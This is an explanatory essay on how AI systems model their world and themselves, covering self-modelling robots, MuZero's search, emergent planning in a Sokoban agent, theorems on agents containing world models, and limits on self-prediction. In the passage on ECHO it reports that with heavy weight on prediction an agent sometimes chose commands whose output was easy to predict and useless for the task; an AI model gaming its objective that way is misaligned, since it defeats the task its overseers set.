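# Self-modelling and world-modelling in AI systems: how a predictor could represent itself and simulate alternative futures

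## World models, self-models and simulated timelines

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how the system's surroundings will develop, including how they will respond to the system's actions. A self-model is the part of the system's predictions that concerns its own body, future choices or internal states. The two are hard to separate because a system that acts, or whose outputs people read and use, affects what happens next. A forecast that leaves out the system's own influence can therefore be wrong even when everything else in it is right.

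The idea of an inner model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could use it to try out several actions and pick the best. In the 1960s, AI researchers wrote such models by hand for tabletops with blocks on them, but could not extend them to messier settings. By the late 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned the approach, arguing that "the world is its own best model". The approach returned with neural networks, which can learn a model from data.

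Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, includes any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to help with understanding, prediction or decisions. The survey *World Models* (2026) starts with a narrower definition, an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions. The narrower definition suits questions about alternative futures, since those mostly depend on actions. Under either definition, it can be hard to tell whether a system has a world model. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect until the researchers blocked 1% of the streets, and then its performance collapsed. A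 consistent street map would have allowed it to find detours, but the system seems to have relied on a very large number of rules of thumb, which are little use for answering hypothetical questions.

### A delivery robot with 30% battery

Suppose a delivery robot with 30% of its charge left has to take a parcel across town. It can take a short, steep route over a bridge or a longer, flat route by road. Its world model predicts its position and charge one minute ahead. To forecast a whole trip, the software feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. This process is called a rollout. It produces a timeline, which is a course of events that a system works out from a supposition, such as "the robot sets off over the bridge", whether or not the supposition comes true.

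"Simulating alternative timelines" is a computation inside the model and gives no access to other worlds or to the future. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls rollouts "model-relative" because their reliability depends on what the model has learned about how things change. A rollout can be coherent and still be wrong.

The robot also needs a policy, the rule a system uses to choose actions. Zhu formally defines a policy as a mapping from the system's task and everything it has observed and done so far to probabilities for its next action. A policy can use a world model without being part of it, and a weather simulator is a world model with no policy. The robot's policy is to compare rollouts and take the fastest route that ends in a delivery. The manufacturer also gave it a rule to return home when its charge falls to 20%, so that it doesn't get stranded.

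| Route | Time | Charge used | Forecast without the go-home rule | Forecast with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge | 10 minutes | 16 points | Delivery, 14% left | Robot turns back at 20%, no delivery |
| Road | 18 minutes | 9 points | Delivery, 21% left | Delivery, 21% left |

If the world model covers only streets, slopes and motors, the robot chooses the bridge. Partway across, the gauge reaches 20% and the robot turns back without delivering the parcel. The forecast had the physics right, since the robot would have arrived with 14% left if it had kept going. But it was wrong about the robot's own behaviour, and it becomes accurate only when the model includes the robot's habit of turning back.

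Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give a vocabulary for this mistake. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions. A model of the agent predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the stream of actions and observations that the two produce together. The robot needed a joint forecast but used an environment model. It lacked self-prediction, which is a system's forecast of its own future outputs or actions.

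Small errors matter more when a prediction also depends on the system's own rules. If the true drain on the road is 0.6 points a minute and the model uses 0.5, the difference would be hard to notice after one minute but would grow to 1.8 points over eighteen. The charge would then reach 20% in the seventeenth minute, so the robot would turn back little more than a minute from the door.

The robot's forecast of its later conduct was too optimistic, but such a forecast can also be too pessimistic. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a card game. In each of three rounds the player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Suppose a predictor trained on players who choose at random is made to play by choosing each card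 as often as winners did at that point in the game. Only a quarter of the random players who open with a diamond complete the set, so two thirds of winners opened with a heart, and the predictor opens with a heart two times in three. It chooses the first card as though a random player would choose the other two. Yet if it did open with a diamond, the same procedure would choose diamonds in both later rounds and win every time.

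Retraining the predictor on its own games fixes this. The calculated share of diamond openings rises from a third to a half, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on the best play. More records of the random players would not have helped, because the predictor was already right about them.

### Agents inside the world they model

An engineer could fix the delivery robot with a line of code, but the general problem is hard. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked on the theory of AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use two characters to explain why in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

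An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it models, and smaller than that world. Emmy is an embedded agent. She consists of the same sort of parts as the world she is trying to affect, has no clean boundary where her inputs and outputs begin, and can reason about herself and change herself. What she will choose is, for her, "just another fact about the environment". Alexei, by contrast, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

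An embedded agent's size rules out a complete self-model. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in every detail, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent. The agent therefore has to work with a summary of itself, such as "turns back at 20%", which stands in for a great deal of control software. Logic also limits self-prediction in ways that no amount of memory can remove. MIRI adds that long-term planning requires an agent to model how it will act later, which the delivery robot failed to do.

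Most working systems are somewhere between the two characters. The robot has a camera, motors and a designer who stands outside it, much as Alexei stands outside his game. But planning uses electricity, so the longer the robot spends on its rollouts, the further its charge falls below the figure they started from. A robot can usually ignore this effect of its own planning, but a system may go wrong if it ignores how people act on its forecasts. Suppose the delivery company publishes a prediction that the bridge will be empty at noon, and cyclists read it and go there. A forecast like this, which changes the probability of what it predicts, is called a performative prediction. Sometimes a forecast is still correct after it has been announced and people have reacted to it, and mathematicians call that a fixed point. MIRI's example of a map of an unfinished road has no fixed point, because the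 construction crew will look at the map and build so as to prove it wrong.

### Three things called a self-model

People use "self-model" for three different things, and much confusion about whether an AI system "knows about itself" comes from moving between them.

A system can appear in its own world model as one object among others. For example, the delivery robot's software might keep a map of the company's six robots, with the weight, charge and go-home rule of each. Unit 4 on the map is the robot running the software. The map may describe unit 4 very well.

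The system also has to identify unit 4 as the thing now doing the predicting. Without that link, the software could correctly forecast that unit 4 will turn back on the bridge and still plan a bridge crossing, as if the forecast concerned some other machine. Philosophers study the human version of this problem under the name of self-locating belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, has lost his memory in a library and can read his own biography without learning that it is his. The philosopher David Lewis described two gods who know every fact about their world, yet neither knows which of the two he is, so more facts about the world would not help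 them.

The third meaning is access to internal states. Suppose the robot's planner stores a number for how close the two routes scored. If that number directly causes the robot to report "nearly a tie", the robot is introspecting, which means reporting an internal state because of that state itself, without relying on visible behaviour. If the robot instead inferred "nearly a tie" from a recording of itself hesitating at the junction, a bystander with the same recording could have inferred it too. Privileged access is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks.

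A system can have any one of these without the others. Lingens has read his own biography but doesn't know that it is about him. Someone who wakes in a dark room with no memory knows that he is the one thinking, but knows almost nothing else about himself or his surroundings. A routine that prints the planner's stored number has access to an internal state but doesn't need a map that includes the robot. MIRI suggests that an embedded agent might store what it knows by introspection separately from its hypotheses about the universe and connect the two with a "bridging hypothesis", but doubts whether this is the right structure.

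There is a little experimental evidence that a system can have one such capacity without another. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, built a very small neural network that predicts four noisy waves, one of which shifts whenever the system acts. The network's predictions fully accounted for its actions. Ye then looked for a record of having acted, using a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a given fact off a network's internal state. In the fifty steps after an action stopped, the probe detected "acted recently" only 12.3% of the time, although Ye had trained the network to store this fact. Storing "acting now" was easy by comparison. In a separate run, a network learned to encode it with 95.3% accuracy and kept 94.9% after Ye removed the training signal, whereas accuracy in a control network, where matched noise replaced the network's own actions, fell from 91.9% to 53.9%,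 close to chance. A result from one toy network does not establish what larger systems do, but it shows that a system can correctly use its own actions in prediction without keeping a readable record of them.

### Three kinds of timeline

Some timelines differ only because the system is uncertain. The robot has no wind sensor, so it might run a hundred rollouts of the bridge route, thirty with a headwind and seventy without. These branches show how uncertain the robot's model is. The robot doesn't choose between them, and at most one will match what happens.

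Other timelines start from a piece of evidence. Conditioning means learning that something happened and updating beliefs about whatever it is evidence for. Suppose that for a year human dispatchers chose the routes, and that they sent robots over the bridge only when ice had closed the road. Most parcels that went by the bridge arrived late, because ice slows everything down. Someone who learns that a dispatcher chose the bridge this morning should expect ice and a late parcel.

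An intervention is a different kind of supposition, in which something is made to happen from outside and so is no evidence about its usual causes. *Causal Models* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as setting one variable by a process that overrides whatever normally determines it, while everything else works as before. If the robot now picks its own routes and picks the bridge on a mild day, the choice does not make ice any more likely. A planner that used the dispatchers' records to condition on its choice would avoid the bridge because of weather unrelated to that choice.

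*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that leave out what the expert was told learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random, treats the pick as though the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty, even though a frog is equally likely. The paper's remedy is to treat a system's own actions as interventions and only what comes back from the world as evidence.

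Not all philosophers accept that rule for agents in general. Under evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, an agent should favour the action that would be the best news, while under causal decision theory it should favour the action with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two may agree if a deliberating agent always believes that it is intervening. That is a belief about itself, so the dispute depends partly on what the agent's self-model contains.

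Questions about what would have happened combine both operations. To work out whether yesterday's late parcel would have arrived on time by road, one first conditions on everything that happened yesterday, including the ice, and then intervenes on the route.

Records of past behaviour are often not enough to determine what an intervention would do. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, constructs a family of simple environments with two possible actions. Any learner that only observes, however much data it has, must do worse than the best policy in at least one of these environments, but a single informative trial of an action can remove the loss entirely. One reason observation falls short is that a system's own policy limits what it sees. Baltieri and colleagues give an example in which modelling what the environment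 could do under any sequence of actions requires infinitely many states. A finite model is enough to predict what happens under one particular controller, because that controller never takes most of the sequences, but it cannot predict what would happen if the controller behaved differently. Similarly, the delivery robot has always turned back at 20%, so its records contain no crossing of the bridge at 15%, and any timeline in which it carries on is an extrapolation.

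## A robot that simulates its body and a game program that simulates its moves

A robot that can experiment on itself can fill gaps like the one in the delivery robot's records by trying movements whose results it cannot yet predict. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that did this. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started with no information about how its parts fitted together.

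### Learning the shape of a body

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then searched for 15 candidate self-models that would have tilted the same way. Each was a simulated body with its parts joined in some arrangement. Many arrangements could produce the same tilt, so the software next looked for the movement for which the candidates' predicted sensor readings differed most, and the robot performed it. The software then marked down the candidates that had predicted the new readings badly. After 16 rounds, it used the most accurate candidate to design a way of walking in simulation, with no further trials on the real robot.

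When the robot chose its movements, its final model had the right arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs. It got the arrangement right in 7 runs when it made 16 random movements and did all its modelling at the end, and in 8 when it alternated random movements with modelling. Most runs with chosen movements still ended with the wrong body plan, and the robot had no outside view of itself to check the model against. Runs whose candidate models still disagreed at the end tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.43), so the researchers used the model from the run with the most agreement. Gaits designed in that model usually carried the real robot forward, though not as far as predicted, probably in part because of friction.

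The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed testing itself, starting from its best model. It kept the arrangement of parts and adjusted only their lengths, which is much easier than starting from nothing. After 16 chosen movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's length (actually 9.7 cm) was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 5.6 cm and 4.6 cm for the two methods that used random movements. The robot used the corrected model to find a new gait and moved forward again.

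Lipson's group later moved to Columbia University and began using cameras. Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* describes the 2006 models as "stick-figure-like" and presents a 2025 successor that learns from a short video taken by one ordinary camera. A neural network receives a point in space and a set of joint angles, and estimates whether any part of the robot would occupy that point. During training, the software compares the model's predicted silhouette with the one in the video. After training, the software can plan a movement by adjusting the joint angles in the model until the simulated arm reaches its target. If the arm gets bent, the predicted and observed silhouettes stop matching, and the software uses more video to correct the model.

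An earlier visual model from the group was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace, according to Neuroscience News' *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself*. Chen and Tan (2026) point out in *Analytic Robot Self-Model* that a model can match pictures well and still have the joints in the wrong places. Their model specifies where each joint's axis lies. On a real six-jointed arm, its median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for the arm's standard model after calibration. The 2025 Columbia method used clean silhouettes against white backgrounds, and *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) adds a clean-up step so that the method can cope with noisy, cluttered pictures outside the laboratory.

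A model of a robot's shape does not predict how the robot will move when its feet push on the ground. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022) gave a legged robot with 12 motors a camera pointed at the floor. A network takes five recent frames and a proposed motor command, and predicts how far the body will shift and turn. About five times a second, the software tries 100 candidate commands in this model and carries out the one with the best predicted result. In simulated forward walking on a rug, the model's average squared error, in normalised units, was 0.0019, compared with 0.0024 for a version with a motion sensor in place of the camera and 0.0031 for a version that received only the commands.

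Hu and colleagues also fitted this robot with a broken hind leg. The gait selected using the old self-model would have moved the intact robot forward, but the damaged robot veered to the right. A separate network estimated the actual motion from the camera images, so the software could detect that it differed from the predicted motion. The robot then moved randomly for about half an hour, collected 7,000 steps of data and retrained its self-model, after which it could walk forward again.

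### Finding the right body

The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that both Columbia camera models assume the robot already knows which body in view is its own. Identifying its own body is the problem posed by unit 4 on the delivery company's map.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a humanoid to tell its own body from others without labels. The robot senses its joint angles, and a fixed camera shows it standing near a person or another robot. The network learns to match the joint angles to the frame taken at the same moment and to reject frames taken at other times. Only the robot's own body helps with this, because the other body's pose is unrelated to the joint angles. The network picked the right body in 99.7% of test frames with a human present and 99.5% of the time in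 simulated scenes with two identical robots. Given the same simulated scenes and joint angles, the general-purpose models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

The robot then learned a three-dimensional model of whichever body it had picked out. The model's predicted shape overlapped with the robot's true shape by 90%, as good as when the researchers supplied perfect labels. When they swapped the two bodies in 30% of the training frames, the overlap fell to 72%, and the model began to include a second body where the other figure stood. With half the labels wrong, the overlap was 11%. Using the model trained on its own labels, the robot touched a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts and reached through a hole in a board to a lamp behind it in 10 of 14. The model contains nothing about weight or balance, so the researchers had to hold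 the robot up while it copied whole-body human poses.

All these models predict what the body will do after a given command, but not which command the robot will choose next. The walking robot doesn't need to predict its next choice, because it looks only one command ahead and then chooses again, but a chess program does, because the value of a move depends on how the program will follow it up.

### MuZero's tree of possible moves

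MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plays board games and Atari video games by searching through moves in a learned model. It is now a historical system, but its design clearly shows where an agent's own later choices enter a simulated future. DeepMind had given MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, the rules of chess, shogi and Go. MuZero learned its own substitute for the rules and played about as well.

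MuZero has three learned functions. The representation function turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the eventual result (the value). Training only requires that the predicted rewards, values and policies be accurate when the dynamics function runs forward for a few moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board.

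Before each real move, MuZero runs many simulations, 800 in the board games and 50 in Atari. Each one follows a path of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The prediction function estimates the value of that position, and MuZero averages the estimate into its score for every move on the path. At each branch it follows the move with the highest value of

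Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value that the move has returned so far (zero for an untried move), P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the search has tried the move there. The constant c is about 1.25 in small searches. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the policy considers likely, and shrinks as the search tries them.

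Suppose a game lasts two moves. The player goes left or right, and then plays safe or bold. The policy gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, and on the second move it gives safe 0.8 and bold 0.2 in either position. Leaving out a step in which MuZero rescales the values, and giving the initial tie to left, five simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score for left | Score for right | Path followed | Value found | Average for left | Average for right |
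| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Left | 0.4 | 0.40 | – |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | Left, safe | 0.2 | 0.30 | – |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | Right | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.93 | Right, safe | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.03 | Right, safe | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

MuZero plays the move with the most visits, which is right, although its policy initially preferred left.

Now suppose that left followed by bold would win outright, with a value of 1. The search has missed this best line of play because the selection rule would not try bold until the seventh visit to left. Left looks poor because MuZero's own policy led the search to simulate only safe play after it. The average for left therefore depends on both the game and MuZero's prediction of its own moves.

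That forecast describes a slightly weaker player than the real one. If MuZero actually went left, it would run a fresh search before its second move, and with enough simulations it would find the win. Training narrows this gap by adjusting the policy towards the proportions in which the search visited each move, here 40% left and 60% right, so the next search starts from a better prediction of MuZero's own moves. The card-playing predictor in the previous section improved in a similar way when it retrained on its own games. In two-player games, MuZero uses the same policy for the opponent's replies, so it predicts that its opponent will play as it does.

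MuZero therefore makes a self-prediction at every branch beyond the first move. This is a limited self-model. The policy's probabilities guide the search, but MuZero has no separate description of itself as a player and cannot report why it preferred one branch.

### What later agents do with a world model

Many later agents practise inside their models instead of searching before each move. The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues learn a world model and then train a policy on rollouts inside it. The current policy picks the action at each imagined step, so each simulated future includes the agent's own later choices. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play, without practising in the real game. Chu and colleagues report that in Atari games, robot control and Minecraft, agents trained on imagined rollouts can match or beat agents trained without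 a model. They reserve the highest of their three levels of world modelling, "Evolver", for systems that gather new evidence and revise their own model when it fails, as the 2006 robot did on a small scale with its own body.

For agents built on language models, the world is often a computer terminal. The usual training method rewards an agent's commands if the whole task succeeds, but the agent learns nothing directly from the text that the terminal prints in reply. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) also trains the agent to predict that text. Compared with the usual training, this raised the success rate on a public test of terminal tasks from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A third model, which had already been trained on some 15,000 expert demonstrations, improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%.

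The trained models were also better at predicting what the terminal would print after another model's commands, so they had learned something about terminals in general. Training on reward alone improved task success but hardly changed prediction. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight on prediction to four times the level they settled on, training sometimes collapsed, and the agent produced commands whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task. A system that both chooses actions and predicts their results can reduce its prediction errors by choosing actions whose results are easier to predict.

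### Planning without a built-in planner

MuZero plans because its designers wrote a search procedure. Researchers have also found planning in an agent that has no such procedure. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a recurrent neural network that carries its internal state from one step to the next and updates it several times before each move. It learned from reward alone and was never trained to predict the next position.

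In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside this network using probes, the simple classifiers that Ye used to look for a record of past actions. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both worked, and their combined outputs showed the agent's intended route well before it moved. The route was often wrong at first and improved as the network kept computing. When the researchers made the agent wait a few steps at the start, its plans got better and it solved more levels.

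Bush and colleagues tested whether the route that could be read from the network's internal state affected what the agent did. They altered that state by adding the pattern that a probe associated with a different route. In levels with a short path and a long one, they could make the agent take the longer path or push a box along it. The plan therefore helped to cause the behaviour. Because the plan also represented the agent's own future actions, this is a clearer case of self-prediction than any of the body models.

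In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Certain groups of units represent moves in particular directions on each square. Learned filters extend a path forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two meet, and stronger paths suppress weaker ones. This resembles a textbook search from both ends, except that the network handles each box separately. Both studies concern one type of network, whose units form a grid that lines up with the board. This layout makes plans unusually easy to store and to find. Finding evidence of looking ahead inside language models requires other methods.

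### A theorem about capable agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, every sufficiently capable agent must learn a model of its world. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The chances of moving between states must never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The proof also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

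The agent must also be good at a wide range of goals. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 80% of the time.

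The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a gate on the bridge opens on 30% of attempts, and someone wants to recover this number from the delivery robot's choices. They give the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can try the gate ten times and see it open at most r times, or try it ten times and see it open more than r times. Each option requires a different first action, so the robot's first action shows which option it chose. For r = 2, the first option has a 38% chance of success and the second has 62%, so a perfect agent takes the second. For r = 3, the first option's chance rises to 65%, so the agent switches to it. The switch at three out of ten gives an estimate of 0.3. A less reliable agent may switch early or late. With δ = 0.4, it could take the first option at r = 2, because that option's 38% chance is more than 60% of the best available chance, 62%.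 The estimate would then be 0.2.

Repeating this for every state, action and possible result gives a complete table of the environment's probabilities. If p is the true probability, the error in its estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.1, the bound for the gate is 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. The bound is much less informative for rare events. If the gate opened once in a thousand attempts, the permitted error at depth 101 would be 0.0047, almost five times the true probability.

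The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce a result on the next step, but not how likely, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices need not reveal any of the probabilities. They also tested the extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error fell as the agents achieved longer goals.

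*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random. Such an agent's preference is the option it takes more than half the time. Its failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would always get at least half the best possible success rate and would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser. For the gate at depth 201 with δ = 0.1, it is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

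Cifuentes also found that simpler bets are enough for an agent that does not randomise. The agent might choose between betting that the gate will open on the next attempt and betting that it will stay shut several times in a row. A perfect agent would prefer to bet on three failures in a row (34%) over one opening (30%), but would prefer one opening over four failures (24%). Those two choices alone place the probability of an opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

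The second extension, to agents that cannot fully see where they are, holds even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals still refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and because there is no penalty for taking a long time. The agent only has to know which bet is better. After its first action, it can do as well as possible on these goals by wandering at random. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and might fail if speed counted. The result is therefore a weak guide to real agents with poor sensors, which usually have to work out where they are.

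The theorem is also consistent with the terminal agents that improved without getting better at predicting text. Those agents failed at most of their tasks, so they fell far short of the competence the theorem requires. Besides, the theorem locates the model in an agent's choices rather than in its text predictions. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes the model, but they don't prove that the agent uses it to plan.

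The agent must model its environment. Each entry in the recovered table gives the chance of a result if the agent takes a certain action. The table may include the agent's body, if joint angles or battery charge are part of the state, but no entry gives the chance that the agent will choose a particular action. An agent that was just an enormous lookup table, with the right action for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem without ever predicting its own actions. The theorem also treats the agent as separate from its environment, like Alexei with his video game, so it does not apply to the idealised agents that have to predict their own actions as part of the world.

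## A computer asked to predict its own answer

A system that has to predict its own actions as part of the world can face a question it cannot answer correctly, however much it knows. The philosopher Ismael gives a simple case in *The Open Universe*. Engineers load a computer with the laws of physics and as many other facts as they can find, so that people can type in any factual question and read the answer on a screen. Someone then types, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?"

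Suppose a computer is asked whether its screen will show "no". If it displays "yes", the screen doesn't show "no", so the right answer was "no". If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes". An error message would avoid a false answer, but it wouldn't give the right one, which would then be "no".

The question is an ordinary one about which word will appear on a screen, and a second computer with a full description of the first could answer it in advance. If the first computer's software defaults to "no" whenever it finds no consistent answer, the second should display "yes". The first computer could also answer correctly a minute later by checking its records.

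The same problem arises when two computers have to predict each other's answers. Suppose computer A has to state whether B will display "no", and B has to state whether A will display "yes". If A displays "yes", B is right only if it also displays "yes", and then A is wrong. If A displays "no", B is right only if it also displays "no", and A is wrong again.

The engineers might try to block questions about the computer's own answer, but Ismael points out that the word on the screen has effects. A camera may record it, and someone in the room may repeat it to a friend. Asking what the friend will hear is then another way of asking what the computer will answer, and in a connected world there is no limit to the number of such indirect questions.

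### A box that does the opposite

The difficulty also arises in devices that don't use language. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the present state together fix everything that follows, so Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed in 1814 that an intellect with complete knowledge of both could calculate the entire future. Such an intellect should be able to predict the box, yet the box will falsify any prediction it receives. Philosophers call this apparent conflict the paradox of predictability.

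Michael Scriven set off the modern debate in 1965 by imagining a person who has the same information and calculating power as the predictor, works out the prediction without being told it, and does the opposite. Donald MacKay applied a similar argument to a brain that runs like clockwork, which changes when its owner learns of a prediction about it. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans noted in 1970 that a computer program could also contradict a prediction, by outputting 1 when it receives 0 and 0 when it receives 1.

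*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the puzzle to two equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A. A device that sees the prediction and does the opposite makes A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution.

Knowing more doesn't help the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the action will be 1. But if the predictor printed 1, the action would be 0, so its conclusion is correct only as long as it prints 0. A faster predictor doesn't help either if the prediction is due at a fixed time before the action, because the device needs only enough time to reverse the prediction.

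### Two theorems about self-knowledge

David Wolpert turned this kind of argument into a theorem about anything that predicts, observes or remembers. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe and defines an inference device as a pair of functions on those histories. For each history u, the setup function X(u) gives the device's configuration, including the question it was asked, and the conclusion function Y(u) gives its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

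Now take any feature of the world that varies between histories, such as tomorrow's weather, and write it as a function Γ(u). The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does Γ equal γ?" That is, there is a setup x that occurs in at least one history, and in every history where X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

If the weather can only be wet or dry, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer about wet weather and another that guarantees one about dry weather.

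Wolpert proves that for every device there is a yes-or-no function it cannot infer. Let Γ be the negation of the device's conclusion, so Γ(u) = −Y(u), which puts Ismael's question about the word "no" in mathematical form. To infer this function, the device needs a setup for the question "does Γ equal 1?" In every history with that setup, Y(u) would have to be 1 exactly when −Y(u) is 1. But Y(u) and −Y(u) always have opposite signs, so no setup works.

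The proof doesn't depend on time, computing power or any law of physics, so it applies even to a device that has unlimited computing power or answers after the event. The impossible question also doesn't have to look self-referential. In a deterministic classical universe, the laws of physics fix which states can follow, in a thousand years, from all the possible states in which the screen shows "yes" at noon today. The computer could be asked whether the universe will be in a state outside that set by then. This sounds like a question about the distant future, but it amounts to asking whether the screen will fail to show "yes" at noon. Wolpert notes that no program can guarantee a correct answer, even if someone writes the right answer into it.

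Wolpert's theorem rules out a device that is right about everything, but he also proves that for any single function, some device can infer it, as the second computer could in Ismael's example. Most users have no interest in the negation of their own computer's output, and the theorem can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary forecaster will be wrong.

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether the system develops deterministically or partly by chance.

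Counting gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a machine with three bits of memory is in a room with a lamp. Its memory has eight possible states. If the lamp can be on or off whatever the memory contains, the machine and lamp together have sixteen states, so the memory can't hold a different record for each one. A fourth bit would double the number of possible records, but also the number of combined states. An instrument outside the room with four bits of memory could distinguish the original sixteen. The limit applies even if nothing in the room works against the machine.

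### The dispute over the cause

Philosophers agree that nobody can correctly predict the box while feeding it the prediction, but they disagree about why. Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the fact that a prediction made inside the universe is a physical event. The laws and the initial state therefore determine both the prediction P and the action A. A correct prediction also requires that P = A, but the laws and the initial state may produce a P that differs from A. An imaginary observer outside the universe, who calculates everything and affects nothing, avoids this problem because its prediction is separate from P and can match A whatever A is.

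Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that this doesn't explain why a perfect predictor and the box cannot coexist. In a supporting example from Rummens and Cuypers, an astronomer's calculation of Jupiter's orbit is also a physical event, but it succeeds because its pull on Jupiter is negligible. Whether a correct prediction is possible therefore depends on how the action responds to the prediction. With two possible predictions, there are only four possibilities: the action is always 0, is always 1, copies the prediction or reverses it. Only reversal makes a correct prediction impossible, while copying makes every announced prediction come true.

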